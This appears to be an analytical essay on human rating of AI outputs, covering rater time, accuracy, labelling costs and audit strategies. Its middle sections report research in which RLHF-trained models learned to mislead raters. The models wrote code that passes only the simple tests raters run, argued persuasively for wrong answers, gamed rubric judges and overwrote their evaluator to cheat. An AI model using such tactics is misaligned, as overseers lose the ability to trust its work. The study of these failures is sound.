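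The other detail is that the instructions changed during the second experiment. The first wave of participants had to use the full 20 minutes, even if they had already reached a conclusion. The second wave could stop early and earned a bonus for each correct answer. Among people without the suggestions, both waves scored 74%. The bonus may have made up for less research, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time either.

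### Long reviews by experts

Experts can make better use of a long review. Patwardhan and colleagues report that in GDPval, OpenAI's tests of professional work, experts took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, just over a quarter of the 404 minutes a professional takes to do the task. The first grading includes reading the request and any reference files, so later gradings of the same task should be quicker.

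Even after reviews of this length, the experts reached only the 71% agreement mentioned earlier. This measure gives half credit when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Experts picking winners at random would have agreed half the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to re-rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. In 23% of these second ratings, the expert preferred GPT-5's work.

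More time probably wouldn't settle these disagreements. Besides correctness, the experts considered style, layout and relevance, which people can disagree about however long they look. The test has no gold labels, so it can't show how much a longer or shorter review would have changed the experts' accuracy.

Agreement also depends on how close the two outputs are in quality. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories, each 400 to 600 words long. The fastest student took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. Two students preferred the same story only 53.8% of the time, when chance would give 50%. An earlier study using the same criteria had found strong agreement, but its stories differed much more in quality.

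Long reviews are most useful to developers when a careful reader can find a definite answer. When the choice is mostly a matter of taste, it would be better to use the same hours to collect opinions from more people.

### Slow objections and tired raters

Raters took longer to give low scores than high ones in *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024). They scored short AI answers to questions about climate change, using a five-point scale to show how far they agreed with statements such as "The answer is accurate".

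This is partly because raters were asked to name a specific problem whenever they gave a score of 1 or 2. But the pattern also held among scores of 3 to 5, where raters weren't asked for anything more. Longer answers don't seem to explain it, because the model with some of the lowest scores often wrote shorter answers.

Noticing a possible fault may slow a rater down by giving them more to think about, so this pattern doesn't show that extra time makes raters more critical. But if objecting takes longer than approving, a tight deadline will cut off more objections than approvals, and the labels will be too favourable. Raters who earn a fixed amount per label would also have a reason to approve, since it takes less time.

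Raters gave most of the individual scores in less than a minute. To find out what raters catch at this speed, Bulian and colleagues wrote 30 answers that each contained a known flaw and gave them to three raters. Without AI help, at least one rater identified the flaw in 83% of the answers, but all three identified it in only 33%. Based on the published figures, a single rater caught the flaw about 59% of the time. If the raters had missed flaws independently, at least one of the three would have caught about 93% of them, so some flaws must be hard for anyone to spot when reading quickly.

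Longer reviews may also tire raters, but there is little direct evidence of how much this matters. The study of AI-written stories lists fatigue as a possible reason for the low agreement. The students kept a steady pace throughout, but that doesn't rule fatigue out, because a tired reader can go just as fast and take in less. The fastest student typically had 108 seconds to read about 1,000 words and answer six questions, and was probably skimming from the start.

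Practice can hide the effects of fatigue, as it may have done for Pang and colleagues' timed readers, who improved from round to round. Accuracy over a whole project is also a poor measure of accuracy in the fourth hour of a session. Developers could measure fatigue by placing items with known answers at random points in each session. If raters do worse on the later items, their sessions are too long. Pang and colleagues included one such item in every ten questions to check that people were making an effort.

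### A rough curve

Giving raters more time probably affects their accuracy in three stages. They first read, and their accuracy improves as they come across the evidence. They then check it, for example by looking up a fare rule or rerunning a step. Eventually they run out of things they know how to check, and more time no longer improves their accuracy.

Suppose a trace takes ten minutes to read and half of all runs fail. A rater's accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 65% during the reading. Checking then closes half of the remaining distance to a ceiling of 80% every ten minutes. After $t$ minutes, the rater's accuracy in per cent is

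$$A(t) = \begin{cases} 50 + 1.5\,t & \text{if } t \le 10 \\ 80 - 15 \times 2^{-(t-10)/10} & \text{if } t > 10 \end{cases}$$

| Minutes spent | Accuracy | Gain from ten more minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15 points |
| 10 | 65% | 7.5 points |
| 20 | 72.5% | 3.8 points |
| 30 | 76.3% | 1.9 points |
| 60 | 79.5% | 0.2 points |

These numbers are invented, but they help separate the effects of different remedies. A good filter shortens reading, and a tool for running code can speed up checking. Neither raises the ceiling unless it also makes up for a skill the rater lacks. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, non-experts may have been close to their ceiling well before the 20 minutes were up.

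Accuracy won't always rise in a straight line in the reading region. If the verdict depends on the way many steps fit together, rather than on a single screenshot, accuracy may hardly move at first and then climb steeply, as the *QuALITY* results suggest. If the deadline falls before that climb, most of the time given to raters is wasted.

Raters can't be relied on to notice when more time stops improving their accuracy, because their confidence may keep rising, as the horse handicappers' did. Developers would have to find that point by experiment. They could take outputs with gold labels, randomly assign raters to time limits of, say, two, ten and thirty minutes, and compare their accuracy separately for right and wrong outputs.

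## How a trained model adapts to what raters check

An experiment like that measures how well raters judge one fixed set of outputs. Once a developer trains a model on the raters' labels, its outputs shift towards whatever raters approve. A tool or a longer time limit that exposed most of the old errors may expose few of the new ones.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs. Fifty are right, 40 fail on simple inputs, and 10 work on simple inputs but fail on unusual ones. A rater who tries only simple inputs accepts 10 of the 50 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 20%. Training on these labels discourages the 40 visible failures. If half of them become right and the other half become programs that fail only on unusual inputs, the model now writes 70 right programs and 30 wrong ones, and the same rater accepts all 30. (These numbers are invented.)

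The false positive rate has risen to 100%, although the model has improved and the rater is working as before. A rising false positive rate alone therefore doesn't show that training made a model worse. It is more worrying if raters approve more outputs but no more outputs are correct.

### Raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They had people judge outputs that language models produced before and after RLHF. The models had 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Raters didn't know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

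One part of the experiment used the *QuALITY* reading questions, with the choices cut down to the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an answer and argued for it. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had the full passage on screen and three minutes to decide. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so raters had time to read only a fraction of the text.

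In the other part, ten students with experience in Python judged solutions to programming problems. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model twice, with a different reward model each time. The first reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about *QuALITY* questions, and the second on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

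| Training reward | False positive rate, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, first reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, second reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

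Raters kept up their effort when judging the trained model. Those judging answers used their full three minutes for both versions. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people do not explain the results. The programming result is the least certain because it is based on ten people ($p = 0.049$).

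### Tests that the trained model already passes

The programming raters could run the code, but training the model still made them worse at judging it. The reward used in training explains much of this. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, but to match the raters' habits, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest.

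This imitated a rater fairly well. Its verdicts correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater and another. True correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests raters tried. The model had never trained on those particular tests, but it had learned to pass tests of that kind.

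A few more tests help a lot when a program's errors are spread at random, as in the earlier calculation. But training on raters' verdicts discourages errors only on the inputs that raters tend to choose, and puts no pressure on the others. Suppose a trained model's program is wrong on 40% of all inputs but only 2% of simple ones. Ten tests drawn from all inputs would catch it more than 99% of the time, and ten simple tests only 18% of the time. (These numbers are also invented.)

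The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clear layout made the error easy to find. The trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but every test the rater wrote.

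However, a fixed rule is easier to satisfy than a group of people. Real raters choose different tests and change them when they notice a pattern, so a reward model trained on their verdicts might have been harder to satisfy in this way.

### What the reward models could see

In the question-answering results, the training signal came from people and models with much less information than the raters, who had the whole passage but only three minutes. The raters' poor performance is therefore weaker evidence against short time limits than it first appears.

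The first reward model was trained on verdicts from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. According to Wen and colleagues, the judges who gave those verdicts had no time limit. However, the study deliberately withheld the passage from them. They read arguments by AI advisers, along with quotations that software had checked against the text, so even with unlimited time they could not find out what the advisers had chosen not to quote.

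Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a larger problem in the code. Neither reward model received the passage when it scored answers, and the policy received only a short extract. GPT-4o estimated that the extract contained too little information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. When Chandna et al. reran the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Because the policy usually couldn't find the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, the policy could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively.

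They then fixed the training for the second reward model by giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switching to a newer language model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the short extracts, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Access to the passage therefore made a large difference. The comparison can't show how much of that difference came from giving the passage to the reward model, because the policy got it at the same time and couldn't have answered most questions without it. Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the repaired model's wrong answers would fool people.

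An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They defend the short extracts as common in training software, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. That is reasonable to study, but the result is narrower than the original paper's title suggests. The question-answering results show what can happen when the training signal lacks the decisive evidence, but they are weak evidence about RLHF when the signal includes it.

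The programming results withstand the criticism better. Training truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

Khan and colleagues found a similar effect without any training. AI judges became less accurate when the researchers selected the most convincing of several arguments from a single adviser and the judges had no other source for what the adviser left out. The judges became more accurate when two advisers argued for opposite answers and the researchers selected each adviser's most convincing arguments.

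### Rewarding the right answer

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of their models on true correctness. They rewarded an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, then had raters judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the harm came from what the reward did not measure rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

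On the reading questions, part of the difference comes from the scoring. The model's arguments were unconvincing, so raters often chose "not sure", which counted as not accepting the answer. On programming, raters' confidence became a better guide to whether the program worked.

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its work harder for raters to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* describes a model that OpenAI trained this way on school mathematics. The model began to solve each problem several ways within one solution, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-verifier games improve legibility*, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily trained solutions as on less trained ones. A model rewarded only for correctness has no incentive to write clearly, even though it also has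 no incentive to mislead raters.

The researchers then added a reward for solutions that a smaller model could verify. People could check the resulting solutions as easily as those from before training, but the model solved fewer problems than the one trained on correctness alone. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite its solution so that it is easy to check. There is also some evidence that training against visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because the flaws that remain are the ones a checker doesn't notice.

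### Random errors and errors a policy can find

Research on automatic checkers, such as test suites and AI judges, helps clarify when mistaken labels do lasting damage. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens.

Suppose a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong outputs and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, at random. Right outputs then score higher than wrong ones by an average of

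$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.3$ and $\rho^- = 0.1$, the gap is 0.6 instead of 1. The policy gets a weaker signal, but it still points the right way. In one of the studies reviewed, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% with correct rewards. (Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so tolerance varies.)

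The formula fails when the policy can find outputs that the checker always accepts. The average $\rho^+$ may be tiny at first, but training moves the policy towards outputs where $\rho^+$ is close to 1. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this by planting errors in a checker. In Gupta and Joshi's account, a checker that wrongly accepted arithmetic answers containing the word "python" reduced the model's accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the planted error occurred only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

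That last result is somewhat encouraging for human rating, because people are less consistent than software. If ten raters each try different inputs, a program that fools one may fail with the next. But when the decisive evidence isn't on the screen, they all make the same mistake, which the policy can reliably exploit.

Weak checks don't always lead to exploitation. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained small coding models on 250 short tasks, with either about three or about a hundred tests per task. The weaker tests rewarded some wrong programs, and about half of those in the main experiment had real bugs. But after 400 training steps, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. Wrongly rewarded programs didn't become more common during training, and the models had already been writing the same ones before it.

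The results may differ from those with the programming raters because the tasks and tests were different. Zhang used a benchmark's ordinary tests on short problems, whereas Wen and colleagues deliberately picked the two easiest tests for problems that are much harder to solve. Short programs also offer fewer ways to pass a test without doing the rest of the work. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The largest gaps between those scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, and more capable models had smaller gaps, though the gaps didn't disappear.

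### Which observations are hard to fake

Raters agree much more when they have written requirements, such as a checklist, but training a model against a checklist can weaken that advantage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions using AI judges with checklists. The models' answers became more complete but less accurate and less concise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge with the checklist preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Stronger judges reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

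The model learned to satisfy items that require something to be present, which often takes only an extra sentence. An item such as "contains no false statements" is harder to satisfy because it applies to everything the model writes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical consultations, where training raised coverage by five points and lowered appropriateness by 28.

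Showing raters the consequences of an answer works better. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant, with an AI model standing in for the raters. For one version, the simulated rater gave feedback straight after the conversation. For the other, it first learned about the outcome, such as whether the product had the feature the customer needed. The first version learned to claim features that products didn't have. (*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF raised satisfaction in a shopping test while making unverified claims more common.)

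Two hundred people then shopped with one assistant or the other. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and 3.69 for the one trained with outcomes. But people regretted 64% of the purchases they made with the first assistant, compared with 23% for the second. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether a richer observation *during training* produces a better model. The training labels came from an AI model and the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, so it needs repeating with human labels and longer tasks.

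The outcome was useful because the assistant's words couldn't change it. The same principle helps to sort the other things a developer might show raters:

| What raters see | How a policy could satisfy them without doing the task |
|---|---|
| Closing message or written reasoning | Write something more convincing |
| Quotations the model selected | Leave out evidence against its answer |
| Checklist of things to include | Add a sentence for each item |
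| A few ordinary tests | Handle only ordinary inputs |
| Full trace | Make errors where raters seldom look |
| Varied tests that the policy can't predict | Very little, if the tests cover the whole task |
| A record of the outcome kept by someone else | Very little, unless the policy can alter the record |

The full trace could rank higher or lower on this list. Software records the commands, so the policy can't invent them, but it can still learn which parts raters skip. When raters search the web, the policy can't rewrite the pages they find, but it can favour claims that popular pages repeat or that no public source can refute. Both checks become harder to satisfy if some raters, chosen at random, check a run thoroughly and the policy can't tell which runs they will check.

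Running code can fall in either half of the table, depending on how the rater chooses inputs. If the rater always tries two easy inputs, running the code adds a requirement that the policy can easily meet, but if the rater draws inputs from a large hidden set, the easiest way to pass is to solve the problem.

Outcome records need protection too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The policy ended up cheating in 99.9% of cases and solving 1.2% of the problems. An outcome record can also leave out part of the result. If raters confirm the Lisbon reservation in the airline's database but nobody checks the fare, training could favour an agent that reliably books the wrong fare.

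Developers can't measure the value of a check only once, before training, because it can change as the model trains. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a fixed AI judge scored a model's proposals during training. At step 16, 18% of the proposals it rewarded were actually worse than their group's average. By step 128, 55% were. Developers using human raters could look for the same decline by regularly having them rate new outputs from the current policy and comparing the ratings with gold labels based on evidence not used in the reward.

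## What each better-informed label costs

Repeatedly checking the current policy takes many labels, and having a rater read a whole trace costs far more than having them read only the closing message. It is therefore useful for a developer to ask how to get the fewest wrong labels for a given budget.

### The cost of one label

The cost of a finished label depends mostly on how many people rate each item, how long they take and what they earn:

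$$C = \frac{n \times h \times w + t + F/N}{u}$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters per item, $h$ the hours each one spends, $w$ the hourly pay and $t$ the cost of tools, such as a sandbox or an AI model. $F$ is the cost of set-up and training, spread over $N$ items, and $u$ is the share of items that get a usable label.

*TRAIL* (2025) is a collection of 148 agent traces with their errors marked. One person spent 30 to 40 minutes marking each trace, and four more people then spent about 20 minutes each checking it, for a total of about 115 minutes. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates the cost at $38 per trace, assuming $20 an hour. That rate is reasonable, since the people who did the first marking earned $12.66 per trace, or roughly $19 to $25 an hour.

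Other work costs more. Niwa and colleagues paid a professional provider $14,632 for 294 hours of fact-checking, about $50 an hour, though the fact-checkers may have received less. At that rate, a *TRAIL* trace would cost about $95.

Set-up time is easy to underestimate. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had a vendor record people doing long computer tasks and then review the recordings. The work took 6,078 hours instead of the estimated 1,960, because calibrating the reviewers added rounds of review.

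Expert set-up work can also save money if it serves many runs. Ma and colleagues describe a project in which an expert wrote down the expected route once for each request, and software applied it to every run of that request, about eight on average. For their own benchmark, they build tasks from parts with known answers, so labelling another run costs almost nothing. This works for purpose-built puzzles, but not for a request that a user has just typed.

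The last term, $u$, matters when raters can't reach a verdict. In the 2024 study of code preferences by Liu and colleagues, efficiency and security comparisons took each developer nine minutes on average, so three developers spent a combined 27 minutes or so on each pair. At $20 an hour, each pair cost about $9. But the developers chose a program in only about a quarter of the security pairs, so each security preference cost about $35.

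### Reported times and prices

Several recent papers report how long their raters took. In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), people looked for invented or unsupported steps in the work of AI agents that monitor industrial equipment. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), data scientists checked errors that an AI judge had already flagged in customer-support and coding runs. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), graduate students decided whether computer-use agents had completed their tasks.

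In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts find the decisive error in each of 184 failed runs, a dataset they call Who&When. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or 84.3 in total, which averages 27.5 minutes per run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report that the experts divided the runs equally between them. Ma and colleagues mistakenly say that all three labelled every run and that the 27.5 minutes is "per trace per annotator". Their price of $9.20 is still right, because they calculated it from the total time.

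The table puts these figures on the same footing, at $20 an hour and before tools and set-up.

| Task | Raters per item | Total time per item | Cost at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one sentence by searching the web (Jain and colleagues) | 1 | 2.4 min | $0.80 |
| Check one claim against supplied pages (Niwa and colleagues) | 3 | 9 min | $3 |
| Find unsupported steps in industrial traces (Badave and colleagues) | 1 | 8–12 min | $2.70–$4 |
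| Compare two programs (Liu and colleagues) | 3 | 23 min | $7.80 |
| Check errors flagged by an AI judge (Pisupati and colleagues) | Usually 1 | 20–30 min | $6.70–$10 |
| Find the decisive error in a failed run (Zhang, Yin and colleagues) | 1, plus discussion and cross-checks | 27.5 min | $9.20 |
| Judge a computer-use run (Sun and colleagues) | 3, plus 2 if they disagree | 43 min | $14 |
| Mark every error in a trace (*TRAIL*) | 5 | 115 min | $38 |
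| Review a long computer recording (Lù and colleagues) | At least 2 review stages | 189 min | $63 |

The prices in the table are for different jobs, so they can't show that one project was more efficient than another. Marking every error takes longer than giving a verdict, and the recordings in the last row had a median of 121 steps. The $3 for a checked claim is also lower than the $7.50 Niwa and colleagues actually paid.

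The averages probably understate what it would cost to review everything an agent does, because researchers tend to leave out the most expensive material. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used only 30 runs of their hand-built agent system on one of their two task sets, because its long logs were too complex to label. Niwa and colleagues removed PDF files from the evidence, since some ran to dozens of pages. This kept costs down, but a claim that only a PDF could settle would be labelled "not enough information".

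A label also costs more when it requires more judgements. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) checked AI search engines' citations by asking raters whether each statement was fully supported and how far each citation supported its statement. An answer with three statements and eight citations therefore needs at least 11 judgements, while rating the same answer for fluency and usefulness needs two.

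Reviews can go faster when raters know what to look for. Lù and colleagues had pairs of recordings whose instructions differed in one important requirement, and they swapped the instructions to make failed examples. Reviewing each swapped example took 15 minutes, compared with 102 minutes for the first review of a recording. The two reviews had different purposes, so the difference doesn't measure time saved. But it suggests that a written list of likely failures could soon save more time than it takes to write.

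### More raters or better-informed raters

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers made 25 quick ratings an hour. At that rate, the 115 minutes spent on one *TRAIL* trace would be enough for about 48. Whether 48 quick ratings are more useful than one thorough review depends on why the quick raters make mistakes.

If their mistakes are independent, extra raters help a lot. Suppose each rater is wrong 30% of the time. The majority of five is wrong only when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

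$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{5-k} \approx 16\%$$

With 47 raters, the majority would almost never be wrong.

None of this helps if every rater is missing the same fact. In one of Badave and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether a chiller's water flow had any anomalies. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent answered that it had found anomalies. Raters who saw only that answer might find no reason to reject it, however many of them there were, but a single rater who saw the tool's empty output would have one.

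Lù and colleagues have some evidence of this from an AI judge. When the judge saw the instruction and only the final screenshot, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on good and bad runs, was 49%. Guessing would give 50%. Polling many judges with the same view would have been a waste of money. (The benchmark is a hard test of a partial view, because its failed examples are competent recordings of slightly different tasks.)

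Most real cases are a mixture. Suppose that in 20% of runs the closing message leaves out the decisive fact, and everyone who reads only the message gets those runs wrong. On the other runs, each rater is independently wrong 20% of the time. Reading the message takes 2.4 minutes. Reading the trace takes 30 minutes, and trace readers are wrong 15% of the time on any run. (These error rates are invented.)

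| Who rates each run | Cost at $20 an hour | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rater with the message | $0.80 | 36% |
| 5 raters with the message | $4.00 | 25% |
| 13 raters with the message | $10.40 | 21% |
| 1 rater with the trace | $10.00 | 15% |
| 3 raters with the trace | $30.00 | 6% |

The first few extra raters are worth their cost because they reduce random error. After that the error rate flattens out just above 20%, and only letting raters observe more can lower it further, because the remaining error is shared among them.

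Reading the trace is the better option here only because its reader is wrong less than 21% of the time, and that isn't guaranteed. Participants in the third Microsoft study gave wrong verdicts on 27% of runs with the original trace. At that error rate, 13 people reading the message would do better for about the same money. The 6% in the last row is also optimistic, because it assumes that three people reading the same trace make errors independently. Jain and colleagues' raters seem to have misjudged many of the same sentences.

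Whether to pay for repeated ratings also depends on what the labels are for. A developer testing a model on a few hundred runs needs each verdict to be right, so repeated ratings are often worth the money. For training a reward model, it is probably better to spend the same money on labelling new runs once each, because random errors partly cancel across runs.

Even in a thorough review, further checking eventually adds little. In *TRAIL*, the four rounds of checking took 80 of the 115 minutes and changed only 5% to 6% of the reviewed steps. A trace has many steps, so the share of traces with at least one correction may have been much higher. But a developer who needed only a pass-or-fail verdict might do better to pay for one check per trace and spend the rest of the budget on other traces.

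### Random audits

A developer can combine different levels of review. The simplest mixture is to have raters judge every run quickly and audit a random few in depth. For 1,000 runs, quick ratings at $0.80 each and 50 audits at $38 each would cost about $2,700, compared with about $38,000 for auditing every run.

Auditing randomly chosen runs gives an unbiased estimate of how often the cheap labels disagree with a thorough review, but the estimate is rough when there are few audits. If 50 audits find five wrong labels, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Fifty audits also have a 61% chance of missing a failure that occurs in only 1% of runs.

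An audit also has to give the auditor better information than the original rater had. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 of their claims, which added about 100 judgements to nearly 6,000. But these people saw only the claim and the passage behind the original label, so they could notice a misread passage but not a better source that everyone had missed.

Measuring shared errors requires auditing fewer runs than removing them through training. In the earlier software installer example, the policy gained by hiding failures until raters noticed about 79% of them. The same threshold applies to the share $a$ of runs that auditors check, so a 5% audit would barely change what the policy learns.

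The developer could make up for rare audits with a larger penalty, as train companies do with fines for travelling without a ticket. An undetected hidden failure scores 3.8 in that example and a reported one scores 0, so to make hiding worse than reporting, the penalty $P$ has to satisfy

$$P > \frac{3.8(1-a)}{a}$$

which is about 15 points when auditors check 20% of runs and 72 points when they check 5%. This assumes that auditors always catch the hidden failure. A penalty that large would also fall on any honest run that an auditor misread, so rare audits need to be very accurate ones.

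### Routing by disagreement or uncertainty

Most of the budget for random audits goes to runs that were already labelled correctly. Sending only doubtful runs to deeper review is more efficient, if raters can tell which runs are doubtful.

Sun and colleagues used disagreement among raters to decide which computer-use runs needed senior review. Three raters independently judged each of 1,128 runs. When all three agreed, their verdict was final. The other 282 runs, a quarter of the total, went to two senior reviewers, who examined each one together. Sending every run to the senior reviewers would have required 846 more joint reviews.

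They could have saved more by calling in a third rater only to break ties, since a third can't change the majority when the first two agree. Any two raters agreed 83.3% of the time, so this would have taken about 2,440 ratings instead of 3,384, or 28% fewer, with the same majority verdicts. But the senior reviewers would not have received about 94 runs in which the first two raters agreed and the third would have objected.

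This method is biased because it treats agreement as a sign of truth. Sun and colleagues later re-examined 373 difficult candidates, mostly ones the raters had disagreed on, and corrected 18 labels. They report no comparable check of the unanimous verdicts. Shared errors would be in that group, because raters who all miss the same fact won't disagree about it.

Raters can also report their own doubts. The Who&When experts each marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those until they all agreed, and then cross-checked one another's work. If all three had labelled every run at the same pace, the project would have taken about 250 hours instead of 84. But self-reported doubt finds only errors that raters suspect. Liu and colleagues' developers, for example, would have sent no security pairs for further review. Routing by an AI rater's confidence, as Jain and colleagues did,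 has a similar weakness.

### AI screening with human verification

Lù and colleagues' best AI judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for reading the files, cost about $0.40 per recording. The human reviews would cost $63 at $20 an hour. The judge's balanced accuracy was 80.9% on the harder half of the benchmark, which isn't high enough to replace people, but they could use it to choose which runs to read.

In Badave and colleagues' data, an AI judge and a human reviewer both assessed 224 runs, and the human found unsupported steps or claims in 153. The published precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 177 runs, including 141 of the faulty ones. If people had reviewed only the flagged runs, they would have saved 47 reviews (21%) but missed 12 faulty runs, about a quarter of the runs they skipped.

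The saving is small because most runs were faulty and the judge flagged half the good ones. If only 10% of runs were faulty and the judge were just as accurate, people could skip about 45% of reviews, and fewer than 2% of the skipped runs would be faulty. Screening therefore suits a fairly reliable agent better than one that fails most of the time.

It also matters which verdicts people check. On the 528 harder items in *AgentHorizon*, the best judge correctly accepted 72% of the good recordings and rejected 90% of the bad ones. A developer could use those results in two ways:

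- If people review only the rejections, they read about 335 recordings. They rescue the 64 good ones that the judge rejected, but 30 bad ones pass as successes.
- If people review only the acceptances, they read about 193 recordings, which saves 63% of the reviews. They can catch the 30 bad ones but lose the 64 good ones.

The second arrangement looks better for training. Rejecting good runs wastes data and may discourage unusual but valid methods, whereas rewarding bad runs teaches the policy to produce more of them. Sun and colleagues give another reason to check acceptances. The AI judges they tested tended to pass failed runs, especially when the agent said it had finished, and relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Screening with an AI judge can therefore bring back the problem that the full trace was supposed to solve.

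Screening can narrow what people look for as well as which runs they see. Pisupati and colleagues' raters reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged an error, and graded only the flagged steps, which took 20 to 30 minutes per run. This measures how often the judge's flags are right, but not how many errors it misses. In Badave and colleagues' study, the judge usually missed certain kinds of error even in runs it had correctly flagged. It identified only 4 of 19 cases of faulty logic and 3 of 13 references to things that didn't exist. A rater who only confirmed the judge's findings would miss the other cases too.

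Raters may also lean towards a verdict they have already seen. Badave and colleagues describe their human review as blind, but the file for each run included the AI judge's assessment, which reviewers were told to ignore at first. In the annotation tool by Huang and colleagues, an AI model answers the human rater's questions first. That could save time, but it carries the same risk of inflated agreement as a shared AI draft. Hiding the AI's answers until the rater has submitted a verdict would avoid this risk but save less time.

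A developer can check a screen by having people review a random sample of the runs it didn't flag. In Badave and colleagues' data, reviewing 10 of the 47 unflagged runs would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty run. At 10 minutes per run, the review would cost about $33.
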